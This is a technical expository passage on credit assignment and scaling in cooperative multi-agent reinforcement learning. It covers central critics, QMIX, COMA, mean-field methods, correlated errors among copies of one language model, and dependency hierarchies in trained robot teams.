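Here θᵢ stands for the weights of the agent's policy network, oᵢ for its observation and Qᵢ for the critic's score. The update makes high-scoring actions more likely.

At the narrow gap, such a critic learns separate scores for "both go" (−1) and "one goes, one waits" (1). These scores stay correct however often the partner goes, because the reward depends only on the two actions. In a longer task the scores still change as the agents learn, because they include future rewards, which depend on the agents' future policies.

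Each critic's input grows with the number of agents, so with one critic per agent, the total input grows with the square of that number. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Jensen and Goppelsroeder, 2026) therefore limits each critic to the k nearest agents, which keeps its input the same size in any team. This method matched or outperformed MADDPG on simple simulated tasks and ran faster than MADDPG as teams grew. It assumes that nearby agents matter most, so it could miss the influence of a distant one.

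A central critic also does not separate the agents' contributions by itself. Yang and Liu compared two versions of PPO, the algorithm de Kock and colleagues used, on a task where agents assign computing jobs to servers. MAPPO has a central critic, while IPPO trains each agent independently. With ten agents, MAPPO scored −29.4 and IPPO scored −28.7, where closer to zero is better. Yang and Liu's own method scored −9.7, so much better policies were possible. With two agents, all three methods performed about equally well.

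*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) reports that MADDPG is no longer widely used, although many later algorithms have adopted its central critic.

### Splitting the team's value

Value decomposition learns a separate score for each agent from the shared reward. In Sunehag and colleagues' method, VDN, the estimated value of a joint action is a sum:

Q(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

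The algorithm compares this sum with the reward the team received plus the estimated future reward, and adjusts all the individual scores to reduce the difference. After training, each agent chooses the action with its own highest score. These choices also maximise the sum, so the team never has to compare joint actions.

VDN assumes that the team's value is at least roughly a sum of separate parts. This holds for robots pushing separate boxes. QMIX relaxes the assumption by combining the scores through a mixing network:

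Q(h, a) = f(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The condition means that raising one agent's score can never lower the team's value. QMIX enforces it by allowing no negative weights in the mixing network. Other networks compute these weights from the full state s, so an agent's score can count for more in some situations than in others. Rashid and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the agents' separate best choices form the best joint action according to Q.

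The estimate can still be wrong. At the narrow gap, a robot does better to go if its partner waits, and to wait if its partner goes. Neither a sum nor a monotonic function can represent this, because both require one of robot 1's actions to score at least as well as the other whatever robot 2 does. The table shows the least-squares fit of each when all four joint actions occur equally often.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | True reward | Closest sum | Closest monotonic fit |
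|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | −1 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Go | Wait | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Wait | Go | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Wait | Wait | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

With the sum, both robots choose to wait, and the team deadlocks. The monotonic fit distinguishes the collision from the other outcomes but gives deadlock the same value as success.

Real training doesn't sample joint actions equally, and as the agents explore less, the estimate fits their usual choices better. Rashid and colleagues cite a consistent result, in which QMIX's restriction could prevent it from learning the best policy and more random exploration made the problem worse. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) tries to overcome this restriction by giving better joint actions more weight in the fit. Another method, QTRAN, can represent many more tasks, but solving its equations exactly takes too much computation. Its approximate version performed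 poorly in StarCraft combat.

VDN and QMIX are equivalent to a coordination graph with no links between agents. This makes choosing actions easy in a team of any size, but the shared reward is still noisy.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

A difference reward compares the team's result with the result it would have had if one agent had been absent or had taken a default action cᵢ:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

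The second term does not depend on what agent i actually did, so any change in its action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount.

If robot 1 goes through the gap while robot 2 waits, the team earns 1. With "wait" as the default, robot 1's difference reward is 1 − 0 = 1 and robot 2's is 1 − 1 = 0. With "go" as the default, robot 2's difference reward is 1 − (−1) = 2. The default doesn't change which action is better for robot 2, but it changes the size of the reward and can make learning noisier. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) points out that a default can also be hard to choose. The method also needs a simulator or a learned model of the reward. With a simulator, each agent requires a separate run, so a hundred agents would need a hundred extra simulations at every step.

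*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes a variant called the aristocrat utility, which replaces the default with an average over the agent's own policy. Foerster and colleagues' algorithm, COMA, applies the same idea to the scores of a central critic:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b | hᵢ) × Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, b))

The sum runs over every action b that agent i could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Suppose each robot goes half the time, and in one run robot 1 goes while robot 2 waits. The average over robot 2's two possible actions is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1. The average for robot 1 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so its advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Robot 2 gets more credit because going would have caused a collision, whereas waiting would only have caused a deadlock for robot 1.

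Subtracting the average doesn't bias the gradient, because the average is the same whichever action the agent took. COMA also doesn't have to score every joint action, because its critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one score for each of agent i's actions. Foerster and colleagues show that COMA converges to a local optimum under the usual assumptions for such algorithms, including that the critic learns faster than the policies change.

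The StarCraft tests of COMA used teams of three to five units. COMA won 87 per cent of games with three marines and 81 per cent with five, compared with 83 and 71 per cent for the best of the other central critics tested. With a mixed team of five, COMA won only 47 per cent, while a simple hand-written rule won 63 per cent. The results date from 2017, and COMA is no longer widely used.

Larger teams require a more accurate critic. If a hundred agents each contribute about 1, the team's value is about 100, and an error of 1 per cent in the critic's estimate is as large as one agent's whole contribution. Foerster and colleagues found that the main obstacle to scaling was exploring together, rather than the central critic. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) notes that COMA also relies on a list of separate actions that each agent has tried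 often enough. COMA therefore does not directly suit a robot that can steer at any angle.

Yang and Liu argue that noise from other agents still grows with team size under COMA, QMIX and difference rewards. For difference rewards, the argument applies if agents' contributions interact, or if the algorithm has to estimate the alternative from noisy results. It fails if the reward is an exact sum of independent contributions and the simulator is exact, because subtraction then removes every other agent's contribution.

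### One network for every agent

Parameter sharing trains one policy network for the whole team. Each agent feeds in its own history and, if needed, a label i:

πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) = π(aᵢ | hᵢ, i; θ)

All agents share the weights θ, so the number of weights to learn hardly changes as the team grows, and each step of a hundred-agent run supplies a hundred training examples. Sharing can also help with lazy agents. If the network does not take agent labels as input, swapping two agents' histories swaps their actions, so no agent can become permanently idle because of its identity.

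The same symmetry can prevent a useful division of labour. If the two robots at the gap receive identical observations and have no labels, they must go with the same probability p. The expected reward is then 2p(1 − p) − p², which is at most one third, whereas a team that agreed on who goes would earn 1. Labels or role information solve this problem, as in Sunehag and colleagues' design. Sharing is harder to use if agents have different sensors or actions. It also doesn't remove non-stationarity, since one update changes every agent's behaviour at once.

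### The largest teams

Early tests of these methods used small teams. VDN's tests had two agents, and MADDPG's included teams of three and six. Researchers have since trained policies for teams of more than a thousand agents, but the largest successes rely on extra knowledge of the task or on agents that barely affect one another.

Yang and Liu trained up to 1,500 agents with different characteristics. Their method, DG-PG, requires a mathematical model of how the system should look when it runs efficiently, such as a balanced load across servers. It adjusts each agent's advantage as follows:

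Âᵢ(new) = (1 − α) × Âᵢ − α × ⟨x − x̃, zᵢ⟩

Here x is the state of the system after the action, x̃ is the state the model recommends, and zᵢ describes how agent i's action changes x. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. If a server's load is above the recommended level, an agent that sends it another job receives a lower advantage. In the congestion game, the variance of the gradient from this extra signal levelled off at about 2 with 100 or more agents.

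With 1,500 agents on the job-assignment task, DG-PG scored −10.4, compared with −10.7 for a central rule that checked every server and −29.0 for random assignment. In a second task, where 1,500 generators had to meet changing power demand at low cost, DG-PG scored −13.8 and the better of two standard control schemes scored −18.2. MAPPO and IPPO failed to converge on teams of this size. After training, DG-PG's agents act without the model, so they are decentralised in the sense used here. But Yang and Liu set α to 0.9 for teams of 100 or more, so most of the learning signal came from the model rather than the shared reward.

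*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) reports a test with up to 1,000 agents. Training took under 27 minutes and produced two policies, one for each type of building, which were used for groups of 7 to 1,000 agents. The running time grew in proportion to the number of agents. The method assumes separable dynamics, meaning that each agent's actions affect only its own state. The paper also puts the usual limit for centralised training at a few dozen agents and notes that a critic with a fixed joint input needs retraining whenever the team's size changes.

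Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid training the agents together at all. Their method, SALT, learns how much it costs one vehicle to reach any given destination and then assigns the vehicles so that the total expected cost is as low as possible. They prove that the best achievable cost for the fleet is no higher than

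min (1/N) × [j(s₁, z₁) + j(s₂, z₂) + … + j(s_N, z_N)]

where j(sᵢ, zᵢ) is the expected cost for a vehicle at sᵢ to reach destination zᵢ, and the minimum covers every way of matching vehicles to destinations. If chance plays no part in the vehicles' movements, the two costs are equal.

SALT worked with 128 agents in simulated grid worlds, whereas MAPPO failed with eight agents after two billion interactions. On a model of southern Manhattan's roads, a policy trained with 20 vehicles ran fleets of 1 to 100 without further training and cut travel time by 15 to 21 per cent compared with a shortest-path rule. The vehicles must be identical and must not affect one another's movements. A central solver makes the assignments, so the fleet is not strictly self-organising.

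Experiments that train teams of language-model agents are much smaller. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of four that shared one policy and one reward, with no assigned roles. For each problem, the algorithm runs eight separate teams and gives every token written by team g the same advantage:

A_g = (R_g − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

This compares whole teams instead of crediting individual agents. Behaviour that distinguishes successful teams from failed ones becomes more likely, while behaviour common to both cancels out. An idle agent on a successful team receives the same credit as its teammates, so only comparisons over many problems can discourage idleness.

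In one task, each agent held a private number and the team had to return all the numbers in order. Teams of four succeeded 93 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the algorithm rewarded each agent only for its own correct answer. Under individual rewards, many agents stopped sending their numbers, because doing so helped only their teammates and earned them no reward. The lazy football player also stops helping its team, but it does so because its shots lower a shared reward. In a second task, searching a tree of rooms for an exit, individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones, since any agent could find the exit alone.

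Jha and colleagues also ran the trained policy with up to sixteen agents. On the number task, it outperformed the alternatives with up to twelve agents, but every method performed poorly with sixteen. The experiments used small language models and only one training run per condition, so performance may drop at a different team size with other models or tasks.

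## Replacing a crowd by its average

A very large team can be easier to predict than a medium-sized one, because chance differences between the agents largely cancel out. An engineer may therefore not need to list the team's joint actions, which are far too numerous to list.

Suppose n agents each choose between two options, independently and with equal probability. On average, half pick the first option, and the standard deviation of this share is 0.5/√n, which is 10 percentage points for 25 agents and 1 point for 2,500. The standard deviation of the number of agents picking the first option rises from 2.5 to 25, but it falls relative to the team's size. We can therefore predict a large team's behaviour quite accurately even though we can't predict any single agent's.

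### Rate equations for simple robots

Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg (2004), in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, predict the behaviour of robot groups without following any individual robot. They sort what the robots do into a few states, such as searching and carrying an object home, and write a rate equation for each. The equation gives how fast the number of robots in that state changes, which is the rate at which robots enter it minus the rate at which they leave.

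One of their examples is an experiment by Ijspeert and colleagues, in which two to six robots had to pull four sticks out of holes. Each stick needed two robots. The first to find a stick pulled it halfway out and waited for help, and it gave up if no other robot came in time. With N_s robots searching, N_g robots gripping a stick and M sticks in total, the rate equation is

dN_s/dt = −αN_s(M − N_g) + α̃N_sN_g + γN_g

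The first term covers searching robots that find a free stick and grip it, the second covers waiting robots that a helper releases, and the third covers waiting robots that give up. A searching robot finds any given free stick at a rate α of about 0.02 per second. It finds any given stick that another robot is holding at a rate α̃, which is 35 per cent of α. In this simplified version, a waiting robot gives up at random, at a rate γ that the designer can choose.

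If robots give up too soon, helpers arrive too late. If they wait too long, every robot may end up holding a stick with nobody left to help. Successes occur at a rate proportional to N_sN_g, which is highest when half of the N robots are searching and half are gripping. Setting dN_s/dt to zero at that point gives the best rate of giving up:

γ = αM − (α + α̃)N/2

With four sticks, the best average wait is about 19 seconds for two robots and 38 seconds for four. For six robots, γ would be slightly negative, so a robot should never give up. Ijspeert and colleagues had found the same pattern in their experiments and simulations.

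Solving the equations for 5,000 robots takes no longer than for five, whereas the time needed to simulate the robots individually grows at least in proportion to their number. But the result is approximate, because the equation multiplies the average number of searching robots by the average number of gripping ones, and the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. If each robot is independently in either state half the time, the equation overstates the rate of successes by a factor of N/(N − 1). The calculated rate is twice the true rate for two robots, 14 per cent too high for eight and 1 per cent too high for a hundred. Lerman and colleagues report that a more detailed model of the same kind matched simulations of groups as small as eight robots.

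The method suits robots whose next state depends only on their present state and perhaps on how long they have been in it. Robots that remember or learn are harder to model, because each possible memory would count as a separate state. The simple version also assumes that robots and objects are spread evenly over the floor. Because the equations describe averages, they are little help in predicting extremes, such as how long the group will take to find the last object.

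### Learning from the neighbours' average

Rate equations require the designer to know how each robot behaves. In reinforcement learning, the agents still have to find a good way to behave. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built the average into the learning algorithm. They assume that the value of an action to agent j is an average of pairwise terms, one for each neighbour k, and then replace the neighbours by their average action:

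Qⱼ(s, a) = (1/Nⱼ) Σ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, aₖ) ≈ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, āⱼ)

Here Nⱼ is the number of neighbours and āⱼ is their average action. For robots with five moves, āⱼ is a list of the share of neighbours making each move, such as 40 per cent left, 30 per cent right and 10 per cent for each of the others. The list stays the same length however many neighbours there are.

To justify the second step, Yang and colleagues write each neighbour's action as the average plus a deviation. The deviations add up to zero, so their first-order effects cancel. This leaves a second-order term, which should be small if the neighbours are similar and interact locally. With a short list of actions, the step can be exact. The average of the pairwise terms is then the sum of each action's pairwise value multiplied by the share of neighbours choosing it, so it depends on the neighbours' actions only through those shares.

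The pairwise assumption is more restrictive. It fails if a robot's push is useful only when two particular neighbours also push. A neural network given the share of neighbours choosing each action can learn that the seventh robot in a corridor causes more delay than the second, but these shares don't identify which neighbour made which choice.

The agents' choices depend on the average, which itself depends on their choices, so the algorithm uses the average from the previous step. In the version given by *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQⱼ(s, aⱼ, āⱼ)), so it favours actions with higher Q-values, especially when β is large.

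Yang and colleagues proved that their method of learning values converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The proof requires the strong assumption that every one-step game arising during training has an equilibrium that is either the best outcome for everyone or a saddle point, where an agent loses by deviating alone and does no worse when the others deviate. In their experiments, the algorithm converged without this condition.

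In one experiment, 100, 500 or 1,000 agents each picked a number from 0 to 9. If the numbers added up to x, the team's reward was x × exp(−(x − 400)²/200²), which peaks at about x = 445. With 100 agents, every method did well, but agents choosing at random would already reach a total of about 450. With 500 and 1,000 agents, the two mean-field algorithms learned and the four other methods failed. At those sizes, random choices add up to about 2,250 and 4,500, where the reward is almost zero. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of team size from the effect of a much worse starting point.

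In a second experiment, 400 agents on a grid chose "up" or "down" and earned more for agreeing with their nearest neighbours. Their choices reproduced the results of a standard physics simulation, including the level of randomness at which widespread agreement breaks down. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which adapts mean-field learning to recorded data, uses the same task and gives the reward as proportional to an agent's own choice times its neighbours' average choice. Because the reward depends on the neighbours only through their average, the mean-field formula is exact here, and the task tests the learning rather than the approximation.

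The third experiment was a battle between two armies of 64 agents. Mean-field Q-learning, which learns the values of actions, clearly beat independent Q-learning. But independent Q-learning beat the mean-field version of an actor-critic method, so performance depended on the learning algorithm as well as on using the average.

### Self-interested crowds and cooperative ones

Researchers distinguish mean-field games, in which each agent pursues its own reward, from mean-field control, in which all agents share an objective. The same crowd can behave very differently in these two settings.

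Suppose drivers choose between a road that always takes 60 minutes and one that takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers using it. The second road is never slower, so self-interested drivers all take it, and everyone travels for 60 minutes. If the drivers all aimed to minimise the average time, half would take each road, and the average would be 45 minutes. Adding drivers does not close this gap, because each self-interested driver minimises their own time rather than the average. Mean-field control is usually the right method for self-organising teams with a common task, and it can also help to steer a swarm's density while the swarm is operating.

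Mguni, Jennings and Munoz de Cote (2018), in *Decentralised Learning in Systems with Many, Many Strategic Agents*, studied self-interested agents. They proved that with infinitely many agents, their game becomes a potential game, meaning that when one agent changes its policy, a single function changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward. Finding an equilibrium then reduces to maximising this function. The agents can approach an equilibrium through a form of fictitious play, in which each repeatedly computes its best reply to the average of the crowd's past distributions.

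The infinite crowd only approximates the real one. Mguni and colleagues proved that an agent's expected reward at the model's equilibrium differs from its expected reward at the n-agent game's equilibrium by less than c/√n, for some constant c. The proof assumes that the agents are interchangeable and that the dynamics change smoothly with the agents' states and actions.

The largest simulation had 1,000 agents, although the paper's abstract mentions thousands. The agents had to spread over a desirable area while avoiding crowds, and their policy and rewards settled after 2,000 rounds of training. In a test with 200 agents and a known solution, the agents' average position was within about 0.007 of the correct value in each direction, but the variance of their positions was about 14 per cent too high (0.161 instead of 0.141).

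Cui, Hauck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior*, studied cooperative agents that each see only part of the system. With infinitely many agents, chance differences between them cancel out, so the policy fully determines how the crowd's distribution changes. A designer can then replace the Dec-POMDP with a decision problem for a single learner, in which the state is the crowd's distribution. This avoids the worst case that Bernstein and colleagues found for two agents. The new problem can still be hard because there are infinitely many possible distributions.

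Cui, Hauck and colleagues proved that the best policy for the infinite crowd is nearly the best for a large finite team, and that the difference in performance shrinks towards zero as the team grows. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, the error in predicting the distribution of a crowd of n agents shrinks as 1/√n. The policy is nearly the best only among those that all agents share and that use no memory. This restriction can hurt performance when identical agents need to take different roles, as at the narrow gap.

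Cui, Hauck and colleagues trained 200 simulated agents to gather in one place or to align their headings. On an alignment scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), the agents scored above 0.9 on every surface and nearly 0.99 on a torus, a flat area whose opposite edges connect. The method usually performed about as well as IPPO and MAPPO, so its main advantage is the guarantee rather than a higher score. When the trained policies were run with different numbers of agents, performance quickly approached a limit as the team grew.

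### When the error stops shrinking

An error of order 1/√n halves when the team becomes four times as large. The usual conditions are that the agents are interchangeable, that each has little influence on the whole, and that no shared randomness affects them all. The rules must also respond smoothly to the crowd's distribution. In a counterexample from Cui, Hauck and colleagues, agents start in place A or B with equal probability, and the rules change abruptly when the share in A crosses 50 per cent. An infinite crowd stays exactly at that threshold, but a finite crowd lands on either side of it by chance. With 2,500 agents, the share in A is usually within 1 or 2 percentage points of 50 per cent, but it is still above the threshold about half the time, and adding more agents doesn't change that.

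The constant c can also be large, particularly in long tasks. Suppose agents tend to copy the majority, so a small imbalance doubles at each step. A chance imbalance of 1 point then grows to 32 points after five steps. Each further step requires four times as many agents to keep the same accuracy.

Correlation between agents is more damaging still. If every pair of choices has correlation ρ, the variance of the share picking the first option is

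(1/4n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, the variance approaches ρ/4 instead of zero. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation never falls below √(0.1/4), or about 16 percentage points.

| Agents | Spread if independent | Spread if correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 18.4 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 16.5 points |
| 2,500 | 1 point | 15.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 15.8 points |

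A million such agents are no more predictable than ten independent ones.

A shared signal can produce this correlation. Suppose that before each run, a broadcast either raises every agent's chance of picking the first option to 66 per cent or lowers it to 34 per cent, with equal probability. The average over many runs is still 50 per cent, but in any one run of 2,500 agents, the share picking the first option will almost always be close to 66 or 34 per cent. Someone who has heard the broadcast can again predict the share to within about one percentage point. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, explain that common randomness can keep even an infinite population correlated. A model may therefore have to track the crowd's distribution given the shared events, rather than one fixed average. Cui, Hauck and colleagues left this case to future work.

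A single influential agent can have the same effect. If each follower copies a leader 32 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses at even odds, any two followers' choices have a correlation of 0.1. Cui, Fabian and colleagues (2023), in *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore model influential agents individually and average only the rest, which they call minor agents. In their delivery task, the learner tracks one truck and the distribution of many drones. They prove that the error again shrinks as 1/√n if each minor agent has a finite number of possible states.

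Their method also makes credit assignment easier, because the learner chooses a rule for the whole crowd and receives credit for the crowd's result. They mostly trained with 300 minor agents. In a comparison with 20 minor agents, the method beat both IPPO and MAPPO on three of five tasks, and it scored 84 per cent more than MAPPO on the delivery task. IPPO did better at holding a formation around a moving leader, and both IPPO and MAPPO did better at pushing a large object to a target.

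### Different agents and sparse networks

A mixed team can be more predictable than a uniform one. If half of 2,500 agents pick the first option 80 per cent of the time and the other half pick it 20 per cent of the time, the share averages 50 per cent and its standard deviation falls to 0.8 points. But the average isn't enough when it matters which agents made which choice. If only half the robots can lift boxes and 50 per cent of the team tries to lift, every attempt could succeed or every attempt could fail.

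With a few types of agent, a designer can keep a separate average for each, as Lerman and colleagues suggest separate sets of rate equations for two robot populations. These averages become less accurate as the number of types grows. If 2,500 agents are split equally into 100 types, each type has only 25 members. If each member independently chooses an action with even odds, the share of the type choosing it has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

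Some methods estimate the crowd's distribution from a random sample. If the crowd is evenly split between two options, a sample of 100 agents estimates the split with a typical error of about 5 percentage points, even if the team has millions of members. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) reports that its method can handle only mild differences between agents. The method also samples all agents with equal probability, which may be impractical when nearby agents are easier to observe.

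Sparse networks cause a different problem. If each of 2,500 agents interacts with only four others, the share of its neighbours picking the first option has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and adding agents elsewhere in the network doesn't change that. The team-wide share may be easy to predict, but a model that gives every agent this average will miss the local differences. Yang and colleagues' formula can handle them if each agent observes its own neighbours because, as *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, it averages over a finite group.

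*Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (2026) extends the theory by replacing the distribution of agents' states with a distribution of neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood consists of an agent, the links around it and the states of the agents it is linked to. This preserves local differences, but a neighbourhood is much more complicated to learn about than a list of the share of agents in each state.

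In a dense network, each agent gains neighbours as the team grows, so averaging still works, although agents may have different averages. If each of 2,500 agents interacts with a tenth of the others, the spread among its neighbours is about 3 points. *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models such networks with a graphon, a function that gives the interaction strength between any two positions in an infinitely large network. Caines and Huang introduced mean-field games of this kind in 2018.

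Averages over actions also become less reliable when agents don't act at the same time. If only three of a hundred agents act at a step, their average has a spread of 29 points, and if none act, there is nothing to average. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) addresses asynchronous action, which is common in teams of language-model agents.

### Many copies of one model

A mean-field model requires interchangeable agents. Copies of one language model with the same prompt and tools meet this requirement, but their shared weights can also lead them to make the same mistakes.

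Suppose each of 2,500 copies has a 10 per cent chance of error. If the errors are independent, a run has 250 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the average is still 250, but the standard deviation is 238. Many runs then have far fewer errors than average, while some have several hundred more. A designer who checks only the average error rate would not notice the difference. The 0.1 is illustrative, and the true correlation depends on the model and the task. Agents that read one another's answers may settle on the same choice, which would raise the correlation further.

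Some of this uncertainty is avoidable. If the copies receive the same prompt and answer independently, the share giving a particular answer will be close to the model's probability of giving it. An engineer can estimate that probability by running the prompt many times before deploying the team. With 2,500 runs, the standard error is at most 1 percentage point. But the estimate applies only to that prompt, and a small change in wording could shift the probability for every copy at once.

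## Hierarchies that form inside a trained team

Training can give one agent much more influence than the others even if nobody assigns ranks, whereas a mean-field model treats most agents as interchangeable. Chen and colleagues found this in their team of three box-pushing robots and call the resulting order a dependency hierarchy. The leader is the robot whose position and velocity most affect the others' moves, though it gives them no orders. A follower mostly responds to others.

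### The box-pushing experiment

Chen and colleagues trained the robots with MADDPG, which gives each agent its own central critic, for 20,000 runs of up to 50 steps. The reward had five parts.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The box moves towards or away from the target | 50 × the distance gained or lost |
| A robot pushes the box | +50 |
| The box reaches the target | +1,000 |
| Two robots collide, or the box hits an obstacle | −50 |
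| A robot leaves the floor | −50 |

None of these rewards is based on ranks or roles, but they do favour contact with the box. Moving the box to a target in the top left corner earns only about 83 points for progress, which is less than the reward for two pushes.

The robots start in a row below the box, with robot 1 directly behind it, robot 2 to the right and robot 3 to the left. In the first layout, the target is at the top left, beyond two obstacles separated by a gap a third wider than the box. The second layout moves the target to the top right. In the third, the target is straight ahead, behind a single obstacle. Chen and colleagues trained a team on each layout with six random seeds, numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the networks' starting weights.

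### Calculating the dependency value

A gradient measures how much a network's output changes when one of its inputs changes slightly. For robot i's response to robot j, it is

∇ᵢⱼ = ∂πᵢ / ∂Oⱼ

where πᵢ is robot i's policy and Oⱼ is the part of robot i's observation that describes robot j. That part has four numbers, for position and velocity in two directions. A robot's final choice among five moves changes in jumps, so the gradient presumably applies to the scores that the network gives the moves beforehand. Five scores and four inputs give 20 derivatives for each pair. Chen and colleagues reduce these to one magnitude, |∇ᵢⱼ|, but do not specify how.

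A robot's dependency value is the strength of the others' responses to it, minus the strength of its responses to them:

Dᵢ = Σ (|∇ⱼᵢ| − |∇ᵢⱼ|), summed over every other robot j

The table gives invented magnitudes for one step.

| | Response to robot 1 | Response to robot 2 | Response to robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1** | – | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Robot 2** | 0.9 | – | 0.3 |
| **Robot 3** | 0.6 | 0.5 | – |

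Each dependency value is a column total minus the matching row total:

D₁ = (0.9 + 0.6) − (0.2 + 0.1) = 1.2

D₂ = (0.2 + 0.5) − (0.9 + 0.3) = −0.5

D₃ = (0.1 + 0.3) − (0.6 + 0.5) = −0.7

Robot 1 leads at this step. The three values always add up to zero, because each magnitude is added once and subtracted once.

### The lead changed during the task

In the teams that Chen and colleagues examined first, the lead changed with the phase of the task.

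| Layout | First push | Getting past the obstacles | Final push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target at top left | Robot 1 (steps 0–11) | Robot 2 (steps 12–37) | Robot 1 (steps 38–49) |
| Target at top right | Robot 1 (steps 0–12) | Robot 3 (steps 13–28) | Robot 1 (steps 29–49) |
| Target straight ahead, passing on the left | Robot 1 | Robot 3 | Robot 1 |
| Target straight ahead, passing on the right | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 1 |

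Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to the robots' positions. Robot 1 starts closest to the box, while robots 2 and 3 are better placed to turn it. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. Swapping the robots' starting places would have tested it.

They also describe the hierarchy as an interplay of "talent" (advantages present before the run) and "effort" (what an agent learns). Learning can explain why two trained teams differ, but not why robot 2 takes the lead at step 12. The networks no longer change after training, so robot 2 takes the lead because the same weights are responding to a new situation.

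### Different starts, different leaders

The random seed affected the hierarchy too. In the first layout, robot 1 led throughout the task for three of the six seeds, and the lead alternated for the other three. Both patterns also appeared in the other two layouts.

When robot 1 led throughout, the values of robots 2 and 3 moved in opposite directions during turns. Chen and colleagues highlight this, but it happens at least partly because the three values add up to zero. If robot 1's value is steady, any rise in robot 2's value requires an equal fall in robot 3's.

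An engineer who knew the task, the rewards and the training algorithm therefore could not have predicted which robot would lead. Six seeds are also too few to estimate how often a team develops a lasting leader. If three of six teams have one, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent.

It is easier to predict which robot will lead after training, because the engineer can run the trained networks and see. But training the team again could produce a different leader. This would matter if, for example, the engineer had given robot 1 the best sensors because it led after the first training.

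It is less clear whether the type of hierarchy affects performance. Chen and colleagues write that a changing hierarchy makes the team more efficient and robust, but they don't compare the performance of teams with lasting leaders to that of teams with alternating leaders.

### What the gradient can miss

A gradient measures how sensitive an action is to a small change, not what caused the action. Suppose robot 2 stops whenever robot 1 comes within a metre. Robot 1 then determines whether robot 2 moves, but the gradient is zero everywhere except at exactly one metre. The gradient also treats the box's position as fixed, so it leaves out any influence one robot has on another by moving the box.

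Similar doubts apply to single agents. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested explanations based on three types of saliency map, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to an agent's decision. They checked the explanations against what the agent would do if the Atari game it was playing were different, and concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it.

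Dependency values also depend on the units of the observations. In the invented example, suppose the robots respond to robot 2 only through its velocity and to the others only through their positions. If a designer measures velocity in a unit ten times as large and adjusts the networks to compensate, the responses to robot 2 rise from 0.2 and 0.5 to 2 and 5. The dependency values become −0.6, 5.8 and −5.2, so robot 2 is now the leader, although no robot has changed its behaviour. Multiplying each derivative by the usual spread of its input would remove this problem.

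The test for a hierarchy is also very easy to pass, because Chen and colleagues identify one whenever one robot's dependency value is higher than another's by any amount. Untrained networks with random weights would almost always pass, so the test can't show that training created the hierarchy. Comparing trained teams with untrained ones would help show whether it did.

A ranking can also hide circular influence. If robot 1 responds only to robot 2, robot 2 only to robot 3, and robot 3 only to robot 1, all equally strongly, every dependency value is zero. The slightest difference in strength would then make one robot appear to be the leader. Trophic incoherence can detect this kind of circle. Mao and Tino (2026) applied the measure to a simulated population, rather than a trained team, in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*. In its usual form, it is 0 if every link runs exactly one level down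 a hierarchy and 1 if influence has no overall direction, as in the circle. For the three robots in the table of invented magnitudes, it is about 0.68, because they all influence one another to some extent.

### From three agents to ten

A team of n agents has n(n − 1) directed dependencies and n! possible rankings.

| Agents | Directed dependencies | Possible rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
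| 10 | 90 | 3,628,800 |
| 100 | 9,900 | about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ |

Calculating 90 dependencies still takes little compute. It is harder to learn which rankings are likely when the number of training runs is limited, especially if the ranking changes during the task. Identifying only the leader is much easier, since with ten agents there are only ten possible answers.

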